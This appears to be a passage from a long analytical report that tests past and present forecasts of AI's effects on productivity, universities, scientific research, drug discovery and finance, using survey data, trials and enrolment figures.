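Humlum and Vestergaard think that Danish workplaces are in the early dip. In those that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output or developing rules for its use. Among all users, 85% put the time they saved into other work. But the same things would happen if chatbots weren't very useful and people spent much of the time they saved correcting mistakes. The firms' financial records available to Humlum and Vestergaard end in 2022, so they couldn't check whether output rose. In EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* in August 2026, Syverson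 himself still treated it as an open question whether AI will speed up productivity growth.

Unless forecasters specify the J-curve's timing and size, they could use it to explain away any disappointing figure, but arithmetic limits how much it can hide. For a gain worth 1% of output to go unmeasured, firms must put about 1% of output into extra investment that statisticians don't count. If that investment is all working time, it averages 24 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. For an extra percentage point of growth to go unmeasured every year, that time has to keep rising, reaching about two hours a week after five years. The J-curve could therefore hide a small effect for a long time or a large one briefly, but hiding a large one for a decade would take an implausible amount of uncounted work.

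Surveys could measure that work by asking employees each year how many hours they spend on AI-related training and reorganisation. Forecasters would also need data on firms' output and hours worked, grouped by the year each firm adopted AI. If the J-curve is right, early adopters should first fall behind similar firms and later overtake them. If firms that adopted AI in 2024 have still not pulled ahead by the end of 2028, a forecaster should stop using the J-curve to explain their low productivity. The comparison has to account for firms' productivity before adoption, because Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were already more likely to use AI.

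## Applying the method to higher education

Online courses are one of the few university technologies for which ten-year forecasts can be checked. The best-known forecasts date from 2011 to 2013, so their deadlines have passed or are close. Forecasts about AI in universities often resemble them.

### The online-course boom

In 2011 Stanford opened an AI course to anyone with an internet connection, and about 160,000 people signed up. Sebastian Thrun, one of its two teachers, later co-founded Udacity, which offered massive open online courses (MOOCs) for free. eCampus News (2014) reported that investors had put more than $100 million into companies like it.

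Hack Education (2013) quotes a passage from *Wired* magazine in which Thrun predicts that in ten years job applicants would "tout their Udacity degrees", and that in 50 years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education. People often quote him as predicting that only ten universities would survive, without mentioning the 50-year timeframe.

The second prediction is for 2062, but its progress can already be checked. The US Department of Education counted about 4,700 degree-granting colleges in 2012–13. If that number were falling by the same percentage each year to reach ten in 2062, about 1,550 would have been left in 2021–22. There were about 3,900. This is evidence against the forecast but doesn't refute it, because closures could still speed up.

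The ten-year prediction came true only if read generously. Many people list Udacity certificates on their CVs, but the best-known degree Udacity helped to create, an online master's in computer science, carries Georgia Tech's name. Thrun had scaled back his ambitions long before the ten years were up. By 2015 he was calling employment the "true value proposition of education", according to *The MOOC revolution that wasn’t* (2015).

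Counting sign-ups made adoption of online courses look enormous, but the effect per sign-up was tiny, partly because few participants finished. *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), by Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente, reports that about 3% of participants in MIT and Harvard's online courses completed their course in 2017–18, down from nearly 6% three years earlier. Among those who paid for a certificate, 46% finished. Many people who sign up for a free course never intend to finish it, so 3% is too harsh a measure. Still, the rate should have risen if the courses were getting better at keeping students.

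Online degrees have lasted. According to the Department of Education, about one US student in eight studied entirely online in 2012, and about one in four did in 2022. The pandemic accounts for part of that rise. The forecasters were right that teaching would move online. They expected new companies to take the students, but existing universities kept most of them.

### Half of all colleges

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor known for his theory of disruptive innovation, made the period's other famous forecast several times, with different deadlines.

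| Forecast | What would happen | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen, 2011 | Half of about 4,000 US colleges bankrupt | 2021–26 |
| Christensen and Michael Horn, 2013 | The bottom quarter of every tier closed or merged | 2023–28 |
| Christensen, 2013 | "Maybe half" of universities in bankruptcy | 2028 |
| Christensen, 2017 | Half bankrupt or closed | 2026–27 |

The first row comes from Higher Education Today's *Are More Colleges Closing?*, the second from Horn's *Will half of all colleges really close in the next decade?* (2018), and the others from ListEdTech. Econlib quotes a version that covers only private nonprofit colleges. Bankruptcy is also a poor measure, because a US college that files for it loses access to federal student aid, so failing colleges usually close or merge instead.

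The number of colleges fell by about 17% between 2012–13 and 2021–22. Another 1,550 would have had to disappear in the next five years for the total loss to reach half by the end of 2026, and nothing like that has happened. If 17% is close to the final figure, Christensen's forecast missed by about 33 percentage points. A forecast of no change would have missed by 17 points, and a simple forecast of a 25% loss by 8. Horn and Christensen also forecast losses in every tier, but most of the colleges that disappeared were for-profit. According to EdTech Chronicle, Christensen had expected technology-minded for-profit colleges to do most of the disrupting.

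Enrollment hasn't fallen either. US colleges had 18.6 million students in spring 2026, 1% more than a year earlier, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026).

### What students and universities do with AI

An important difference between current forecasts and the MOOC forecasts is that students adopted AI without waiting for their universities. In early 2025 Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute found that 92% of undergraduates used AI, up from 66% a year before. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a survey of computing students, found that about half of those at universities and two thirds of those at colleges generated code with AI at least weekly.

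Assessment is already changing as a result. Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026), a newsletter that an AI model compiles and a staff member reviews, describes two large studies that found a gap between homework scores and exam performance in courses exposed to AI. One followed 26,811 students over time, and the other was a Berkeley analysis of 500,000 grades. Homework grades are therefore becoming a worse guide to what students can do alone.

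Some instructors have responded by grading something other than homework. In a probability course described in *What's Old Is New* (2026), students in one group still handed in homework but were graded on their performance in small-group tutorials. The other group had graded homework and optional weekly sections. The tutorial group learned more, though perhaps partly because its members spent more time on the course.

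### Trials of AI tutors

The University of Maryland built an AI assistant and planned to offer it to all 40,000 students, but the provost asked for a trial first, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*. In autumn 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reports that, among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses the drop was 0.29, with weaker statistical support. Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

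The provost is one of the paper's authors, so the university published a result against its own interests. But the size of the effect is a reason to doubt the result. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it once. If the users accounted for the whole drop, their grades must have fallen by 0.37 / 0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations. That would put an average student in the bottom 1% of the class, which is not a believable effect for a chatbot that most users opened once or twice.

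So either access affected students who never opened the assistant, or the two groups differed for other reasons. Access might have had an effect if students took the official tool as permission to use ChatGPT for everything. But instructors set final grades, and with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could shift the average substantially. Bartanen considers many of the paper's main claims unsupported or wrong.

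The trial also barely tested tutoring. The assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11% were for practice or test preparation. Students in both groups could also use other chatbots. The trial is decent evidence that adding another chatbot to a course page doesn't raise grades, but only weak evidence that it lowers them.

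*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from a larger trial, in which instructors designed their own AI tools for 55 applied science and mathematics classes with 7,200 students. Instructors built practice tutors, coaches that asked questions instead of giving answers, and simulated business partners for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start at once or a term later, and compared each class's exam results with those of earlier years. Scores in exams without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted equally and by 0.32 when each student did.

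| | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | One university chatbot, mostly on default settings | Different tools that instructors designed for their own classes |
| Instructors | 30 at one university | Instructors of 55 classes at 19 universities |
| Outcome | Final course grade | Mostly supervised exams on paper |
| Effect, in standard deviations | −0.37 (same course), −0.29 (all courses) | +0.26 (classes), +0.32 (students) |
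| Main weakness | Few students used the tool | Designing a tool may itself improve a course |

The last row matters for forecasts because some of the gain may come from the instructor's effort in designing the tool. An instructor who spends weeks designing an AI tool also thinks hard about where students get stuck, and the control classes had no equivalent preparation. The class-level confidence interval, from 0.02 to 0.51, also includes very small effects.

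Smaller trials mostly support the idea that how students use AI matters more than whether they have it. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) found that encouraging econometrics students in Chile to use a course assistant had no effect, while guidance on how to use it improved final exam results. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equal gains on questions from the GRE, a graduate admissions test.

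It is less clear what good guidance looks like. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 students a 25-minute study session before a test. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* reports that access to a tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use the tutor from the start scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who first had to read alone, although many teachers would have expected the opposite. A session this short can't show how tutoring affects learning over a whole degree.

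Low use also shrinks the average gain. If a tool raises its users' scores by 0.3 but only 15% of students use it, the average across all students rises by 0.045, too little for most universities to notice.

### Why fewer students choose computer science

Computer and information science enrolment fell 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programmes in autumn 2026, according to preliminary figures in the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Palmer and Knott (2026), in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, note that only about 46% of institutions had sent in data, so the figures will probably change in January, though the direction is unlikely to change. Enrolment in the field at four-year colleges had already fallen 8.1% the year before, from 659,700 to 606,100.

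A shortage of young people can't explain the drop in computing, because total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6% and health majors at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%. Students may be leaving because AI is taking over the field, but these figures don't rule out every other explanation.

The decline in computer-science enrolment may have causes other than AI. Jacob Light, a Stanford economist who found the same decline in course records from 1,019 colleges, lists five possible causes: fewer jobs for junior developers, doubts about the value of the degree, weaker preparation in maths, demographic shifts linked to immigration, and the rise of data science. His data can't separate their effects, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*. AI could have caused the first two, but the pandemic hiring boom also ended in those years.

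TechSpot reports that Berkeley officials think data science and related majors may be absorbing some of the students who would have chosen computer science. Government Technology's *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s* reports that San Diego was the only University of California campus where computer science enrolment did not fall in 2025, and also the only one to have launched an AI major. Another problem for the AI explanation is that enrolment also fell after the dot-com crash, before chatbots could write code.

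The graduate figures are even harder to attribute. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* mentions visa and immigration problems among the reasons for a 26% fall in master's students. New limits on federal loans for graduate students took effect in 2026. The decline in 2025 also extended well beyond computing (Quinn, 2026, *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*).

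In the Computing Research Association's sample, the number of new computer science majors kept rising until 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, and then fell by 12.9% in 2025. This delay fits a reaction to a bad job market better than a reaction to the technology itself. High-school students in *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* also said that generative AI had little influence on whether they would study computing, though people aren't always good judges of their own motives. AI probably contributed to the fall, mainly through jobs, but nobody can yet say how much. A better test would compare computing with other subjects that lead to jobs highly exposed to AI. If AI is the main cause, enrollment in those subjects should be falling too.

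### What slows universities down, and what doesn't

A degree gives employers evidence of a graduate's knowledge, admission to a selective institution, and persistence over several years. A MOOC certificate didn't show the last two, and studying with an excellent AI tutor won't either, so better teaching software alone gives students little reason to skip university. If AI makes grades untrustworthy, employers may rely less on degrees and more on their own tests, but universities can use supervised exams to keep grades reliable.

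Accreditation and funding also protect existing universities. US students can use federal grants and loans only at accredited institutions, and a new college usually needs years to qualify. Instructors mostly decide how to teach. Li and colleagues mention that active learning, in which students solve problems in class instead of only listening, raises results in science courses by 0.47 standard deviations on average. That is more than their own AI tools achieved, yet lectures remain common.

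Student demand changes much faster than institutions do. Computing enrolment at four-year colleges may have shrunk by a fifth in two years, while departments were still adjusting to the boom. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that Northwestern University had doubled its computer science staff, who now teach more students from other majors. A forecaster should therefore expect students to change subjects within a few years, but institutions to take decades to change. A fall in tuition income could speed up institutional change at colleges that depend on it.

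### A question for 2036

One question to forecast is how many undergraduates at US four-year colleges will be enrolled in computer and information science in autumn 2036. Below is the question in a form that can be judged.

| | |
|---|---|
| Measure | Undergraduates at four-year colleges in the "computer and information sciences" category, as defined in 2026 |
| Source | The Clearinghouse's final autumn report, or the Department of Education's enrolment data if it stops |
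| Present value | About 531,000 in autumn 2026 (606,100 less 12.4%), until the final figure replaces it |
| No-change baseline | 531,000 |
| Trend baseline | 640,000 |
| Forecast | Median 550,000, with an 80% chance of 300,000–900,000 |
| Comparison | Enrolment in engineering and data science over the same years |
| Judge | A named education statistician, if the categories change |

The trend baseline depends heavily on where the trend starts. If the latest yearly fall of 12.4% continued, 141,000 students would be left in 2036. Enrolment in the Computing Research Association's sample grew by about 5% a year between 2020 and 2025, which would give 865,000 if it continued. The 640,000 figure combines that growth with the 2026 fall, for an average of about 1.9% a year over six years. It is rough because it mixes two samples, but it includes both a boom and a bust. The forecast is a judgement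 call. It is close to "no change" because computing has recovered from a bust before, and its range is wide because AI might change programming permanently.

The comparison row is needed because the total alone isn't enough to identify AI's effect. If computing shrinks while data science grows by the same number of students, students have only moved to a major with a different name. If engineering shrinks too, the cause is probably broader than AI's ability to write code.

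The number of new majors is the best early sign, since it changes several years before the number of degrees does. Two consecutive years of growth by 2029 would favour the upper half of the range. Enrolment in high-school courses is an even earlier sign. Education Week (2025) reports that 6.1% of eligible students took computer science in 2024–25, down from 6.4% the year before. If hiring of junior developers recovers and enrolment doesn't follow within about three years, students will have turned away from computing for some reason other than the job market.

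## Applying the method to scientific research

People who predict that AI will speed up science may mean that it will solve open problems, that researchers will publish more papers, or that useful results such as approved medicines will arrive sooner. The forecasting panel LEAP asks about each separately, which is sensible because progress on them differed widely by late 2026. AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, and scientists who used it were publishing more papers, but the FDA had not yet approved a drug that AI discovered. The materials paper that MIT disowned was exciting partly because it seemed to show gains from discovery through to product.

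### Problems solved ahead of schedule

Murphy and colleagues reported that in 2025 the median expert on LEAP gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The median forecasts for 2030 were only about 20% for both experts and superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude.

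The Riemann Hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes it as the claim that each number *x* behaves roughly as if it had a 1 in ln *x* chance of being prime, and that the count of primes up to *n* differs from the resulting estimate by little more than √*n*. For the 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, that means an error of at most about 1.1 million.

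Alpöge published 17 million lines of code, without a paper, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The computer could still check the wrong theorem, or its software could have a bug. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers tested for both problems. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the result. Two of those checkers come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false result.

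Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two numbers that can be calculated from any square grid of numbers. The determinant and the permanent have almost the same formula, except that the determinant subtracts half of the terms and the permanent adds them all. For an *n* × *n* grid, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The conjecture was that no fixed power is enough for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof puts the minimum at

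exp(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3)),

where *c* is a constant. Since *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* × log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows *k* × log *n* whatever *k* is, no fixed power suffices. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, so it is slightly weaker but proves the same conjecture. Both companies supplied Lean versions. When the Riemann proof came out, Aaronson noted that nobody had needed to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been wrong.

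One surprise is weak evidence that a panel forecasts badly, but this one came four years before the 2030 deadline, and the forecasts were too low, as they were for benchmarks. Some panelists had probably also discounted a correct prediction because of who made it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. His date was only a few months early, although a rival's model solved the problem. The Next Web reported that as late as June 2026 a group of mathematicians advised policymakers "Don't believe the hype", because technology companies had a commercial incentive to overstate what their products could do. The companies did have that incentive, but their claims were coming true by then.

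Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have said the time to start worrying was when AI solved a Millennium problem. He complains that people now concede each achievement and name a new one as the real test. Writing the test down in advance makes that harder, but two existing forecasting questions might not count the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. LEAP's 2030 question depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait, which starts only when a qualifying outlet publishes the solution. Alpöge said that written versions of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. If no qualifying outlet publishes a suitable version by the end of 2028, the proof can't make LEAP's question resolve "yes". A Metaculus (2024)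 question, where the median date was December 2035, requires the AI to have worked independently, but Alpöge guided Claude for months.

### Whether anyone understands the proofs

A Lean certificate can establish that a theorem is true even when nobody knows why it is true. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as exactly solving a famously difficult class of problems. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told him that its proof felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

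Twenty-five Fields Medallists had objected to this kind of progress a month earlier in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They argued that solving a famous problem used to usually require a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn it from a textbook. Rapid announcements of which statements are true or false skip that work, and the medallists fear that students will have less to learn from.

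Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of understanding and proof have changed before. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, an argument spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. This is a good precedent for accepting a proof that no one person fully understands, but a weaker one for accepting a proof that nobody has read, because people wrote those pages and somebody understood each part.

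Forecasters don't have to settle this dispute, but they can no longer measure understanding by solved problems. A better measure would be the year a graduate textbook first contains a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson expects it to take years to distill the ideas.

### More papers

Two large studies cover the second outcome. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) used a language model to find AI-based research among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who did such research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI-based research covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. AI needs data, so it tends to draw scientists to questions that already have plenty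 of it.

Well-funded laboratories can afford AI and can also publish more without it, so the threefold difference doesn't mean that AI tripled anyone's output. The study covers papers going back to 1980, so it mostly concerns AI as a research method rather than chatbots that help with writing.

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, published in *Science*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied about 2.1 million papers posted online before peer review. They used the wording of abstracts to date each author's first use of a language model, then compared output before and after that date with the output of authors who showed no sign of using one. Output rose by about 36% in an archive dominated by physics, mathematics and computing, 53% in one for biology and 60% in one for social science. This design handles differences between authors better, although someone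 who starts using a language model because they have three papers to finish would still look more productive afterwards.

More papers need not contain more findings. An author who spreads the same results over four papers instead of three has raised output by a third. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that readers are losing a way to tell good papers from bad. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication for papers written without a language model, but with a worse chance for papers written with one. Authors who used language models did cite a wider range of earlier work. That is compatible with the narrowing in the other study, which measured the topics of papers, not their citations.

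### AI research on AI

An AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, so faster science should show up there early. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. An internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

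The two statements can both be true. Suppose the index normally rises by 10 points a year, but improvements have become harder to find and researchers without AI would now manage only 7. If AI supplies the other 3, progress stays on trend and AI still accounts for 30% of it. The lab also released its newest models between the two statements. The October report deserves more weight because it names measures that others can check again next year. Its finding was also less flattering to the company, though a lab facing calls to slow down has some reason to play down its speed. Neither statement contradicts METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, because that estimate covers a different company and uses a different measure.

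### From protein structures to medicines

AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. A 2025 analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new structures from experiments, even though one might have expected the system to replace such experiments. Clinical articles were also about twice as likely to cite research related to AlphaFold as other structural biology. However, the laboratories that adopted it may already have been more productive, and a citation in a clinical article doesn't show that the research led to a treatment.

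Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that fits it. The molecule will benefit patients only if acting on that protein changes the disease, and drug companies find that out mostly in clinical trials. The usual rates below are FDA figures from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. *Redefining drug discovery* gives the rates for AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023.

| Phase | What it tests | Drugs that usually move on | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded |
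|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and dose, in 20–100 people | About 70% | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| 2 | Whether it seems to work, in up to several hundred patients | About 33% | About 40%, from a smaller sample |
| 3 | Whether it beats the alternative, in 300–3,000 patients | 25–30% | No rate yet |

Many articles compare the 88% with a historical range of 40–65%, which makes AI look much better at Phase 1. But with only 24 drugs, the true rate could be from about 68% to 97%, a range that includes the FDA's usual 70%. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies supplied much of the data themselves and used the label "AI-discovered" loosely. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from Bender and colleagues that most of these drugs act on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

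Even if the Phase 1 advantage is real, it does little to raise a drug's chance of getting through Phase 3. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains the pattern by saying that AI designs well-behaved molecules, which is what Phase 1 mainly tests, but doesn't yet identify which biological targets are worth pursuing. At the usual success rates, about 6% of drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. Raising the Phase 1 rate to 88% without changing the others would increase that to 8%.

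Some drugs developed with AI have already failed in the same ways other drugs do. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that DSP-1181's developers dropped it after Phase 1, despite its good safety record.

By 2023, 75 AI-discovered molecules had entered trials. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* cites a 2026 conference abstract with a count of 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies. Some of the increase may come from the broader label. One of the most advanced candidates is rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease. AI helped to find both its target and the molecule. After encouraging results in a trial of 71 patients, the first Phase 3 patient received a dose on 9 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs.

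Diogo Rau, an executive at the drug company Eli Lilly, predicted that an AI-discovered drug could reach the market by 2030, according to Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising*. Phase 3 takes one to four years and the FDA then needs time to review the results, so rentosertib could meet that date but has little room for delay. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, could reach the market much sooner, since the FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). But its discoverers relied heavily on physics simulations, with some machine learning, and people disagree about whether that makes it an AI drug. Rau didn't define the term, so his prediction could come true in 2027 if zasocitinib counts, or fail if it doesn't and rentosertib is delayed.

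Better AI can't quickly remove most of the delay in developing a new drug. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development. If the work before trials takes another five years and AI halves that time, the total falls by 19%, from 13.3 years to 10.8.

### How many AI-designed drugs by 2036?

A question about approved drugs tests the outcome that patients care about, and it has a clear source.

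| | |
|---|---|
| Question | How many AI-designed drugs will the FDA have approved by 31 December 2036? |
| What counts | New drugs, including biological ones, whose molecule a machine-learning model generated or picked out, according to a paper or company filing from before Phase 3. Zasocitinib doesn't count |
| Source | The FDA's lists of new approvals |
| No-change baseline | 0 |
| Base-rate baseline | 9 |
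| Forecast | Median 6, with an 80% chance of 2–14 |
| Comparison | All new drugs the FDA approves, recently about 50 a year |
| Judge | Three named medicinal chemists, by majority |

The base-rate baseline multiplies the 117 drugs by 7.9%, the share of drugs entering Phase 1 that eventually win approval, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. The forecast is a judgement call, and is lower than the baseline because the stricter definition might exclude half of the 117. New candidates make up some of the difference, but the median time in trials is 8.3 years, so most that start after September 2028 will finish too late.

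The comparison matters because an AI-designed drug may replace one that the same company would have developed anyway. If AI adds to the supply of medicines, total approvals should rise too, although they vary a lot from year to year.

Six approvals would be about 1% of the roughly 500 new drugs expected over the decade. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of experts on LEAP expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least 50% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less. For the optimists to be right, a few AI-discovered drugs would have to sell enormously well, trials would have to become much faster, or the definition of "AI-discovered" would have to loosen. A looser definition is quite likely, since most chemists will probably use AI for some part of their work by then.

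The best early sign is the success rate in Phase 2, where AI has shown no clear advantage so far. If 30 of the next 50 AI-designed drugs to finish that phase succeed, luck is unlikely to be the reason, and the forecast should rise. Rentosertib's Phase 3 result will attract more attention, but it covers only one drug. Approval of zasocitinib in March should barely change the forecast.

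## Applying the method to finance

Banks and investors are helping to pay for the boom in data centres, and they also use AI in their own work. Forecasters have expected technology to transform that work for decades, and the dates they set for several of their predictions have now passed.

### Robo-advisers

A robo-adviser is an online service that uses an algorithm to choose and maintain a customer's investments, usually for a much lower fee than a human adviser charges. In June 2015 the consultancy A.T. Kearney forecast that robo-advisers would manage 5.6% of investable assets in the United States ($2.2 trillion) by 2020, up from 0.5%, according to InvestmentNews' *Most investors likely to use robo-advice* (2015).

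| Forecaster | Forecast of assets around 2020 |
|---|---|
| BI Intelligence, worldwide | About $8 trillion |
| A.T. Kearney, US | $2.2 trillion |
| Cerulli Associates | $489 billion |
| MyPrivateBanking, worldwide | $255 billion |

The first row comes from *The Robo-Advising Report* by Kocianski, the third from *2,500% asset growth projected for robo-advice platforms* in InvestmentNews (2015), and the last from CFA Institute Magazine (2015).

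In February 2020 American robo-advisers managed a little more than $220 billion, just over a tenth of the $2.2 trillion Kearney had forecast, according to The Globe and Mail's *Waiting for the robo-revolution* (2020). Cerulli's forecast was about twice the actual figure. MyPrivateBanking's worldwide forecast of $255 billion was close, because American firms held 83% of the world's robo-advised assets in 2014, and 83% of $255 billion is $212 billion. KPMG (2016) had printed Kearney's figure beside a projection of $500 billion, but Kearney's was the one people still quoted in 2020.

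Kearney sells advice to financial firms, which had more reason to buy it if new rivals were about to take their customers. Its evidence was also thin. Only 20% of the 4,000 consumers it surveyed had heard of robo-advisers, yet the study's author said that "awareness is high". 14% were very or extremely likely to use one, and another 36% chose "somewhat likely", which did not commit them to moving their savings.

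By 2024 robo-advisers managed between $634 billion and $754 billion, according to Morningstar's *The Best Robo-Advisors of 2025* (2025). That was about a third of the forecast for 2020, and only 2% of the US retail market. Established firms such as Vanguard had copied the method and taken much of the business. Financial Planning's *Your Industry Is Being Disrupted. Here's What You Need to Know* noted early on that some of these firms' growth came from moving existing customers' money onto the new platforms, so the totals overstate how many people left a human adviser. Traditional advice has kept growing. The number of advisory firms registered with the US securities regulator rose by 4.2% in 2025, to 16,544, according to InvestmentNews' *RIA industry hits record highs across the board in 2025* (2026).

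### Blockchain and settlement

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep and check together. Banks each keep their own records and spend heavily on making them agree, so a shared record looked like an obvious way to save money. In 2015, Belinky, Rennick and Veitch estimated that blockchain could save banks $15–20 billion a year by 2022. They worked for Santander's venture capital arm, a consultancy and an investor in financial technology. In January 2017, McKinsey forecast savings of $110 billion over three years, according to Finextra's *Blockchain could slash investment banks' costs by 30%* (2017). A week later, Accenture forecast that eight large investment banks could save $8–12 billion a year by 2025, according to Irrera and Kelly's *Blockchain could save investment banks up to $12 billion a year* (2017).

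Accenture's estimate combined detailed data on what the eight banks were spending with assumptions about how blockchain would change that spending. The data made the estimate look more rigorous than most, but the savings depended on the assumptions. *Blockchain Technology Could Reduce Investment Banks’ Infrastructure Costs by 30 Percent* (2017) also openly states Accenture's interest in helping banks move quickly from trials to working systems.

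In December 2017 the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) announced that a blockchain would replace CHESS, its system for settlement, the step after a trade in which shares and money change hands. Parliament of Australia's *The ASX CHESS Replacement Project* sets out what followed. The launch date slipped from April 2021 to April 2023. In February 2022 ASX still described the project as on track, but nine months later an outside review found that the software was only 63% complete. ASX stopped work and wrote off A$245–255 million (ASX, 2022). Brokers and software suppliers had spent tens of millions more preparing for the new system.

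Accenture's reviewers questioned why ASX needed the part of a blockchain that lets computers agree on a record. That part is useful when no single organization is in charge of the record, but ASX was in charge of this one. The head of another market infrastructure firm said in BNN Bloomberg's *Australian bourse pauses delayed blockchain project after review* (2022) that ASX had made the job harder by trying to replicate its existing system.

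Banks don't publish how much blockchain saves them, so nobody can check the forecast dollar amounts exactly. But the forecasts almost certainly failed, because the savings depended on banks giving up their separate records. On 28 October 2026, *DTCC launches tokenisation service with 19 firms signed up* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that the main US securities depository had begun to offer digital versions of securities it already holds. The service adds blockchain to the old system without replacing it. DTCC's stated aims are more liquidity, easier use of securities as collateral and better use of capital (DTCC, 2026), not the cheaper record-keeping that Accenture had promised.

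### Citi's forecast of bank jobs

In March 2016 Citigroup analysts forecast in *Digital Disruption* (Ghose, Tian and colleagues, 2016) that US banks would employ 1.8 million people in 2025, down from 2.6 million in 2015, and that the number at European banks would fall from 2.9 million to 1.8 million. They expected automation to speed up the existing decline in staff numbers from 2% to 3% a year as customers moved to mobile banking and branches closed. They also calculated that pre-tax profits at banks in Europe, Japan and the US would rise by 39% if their costs were as low relative to income as those of Nordic banks.

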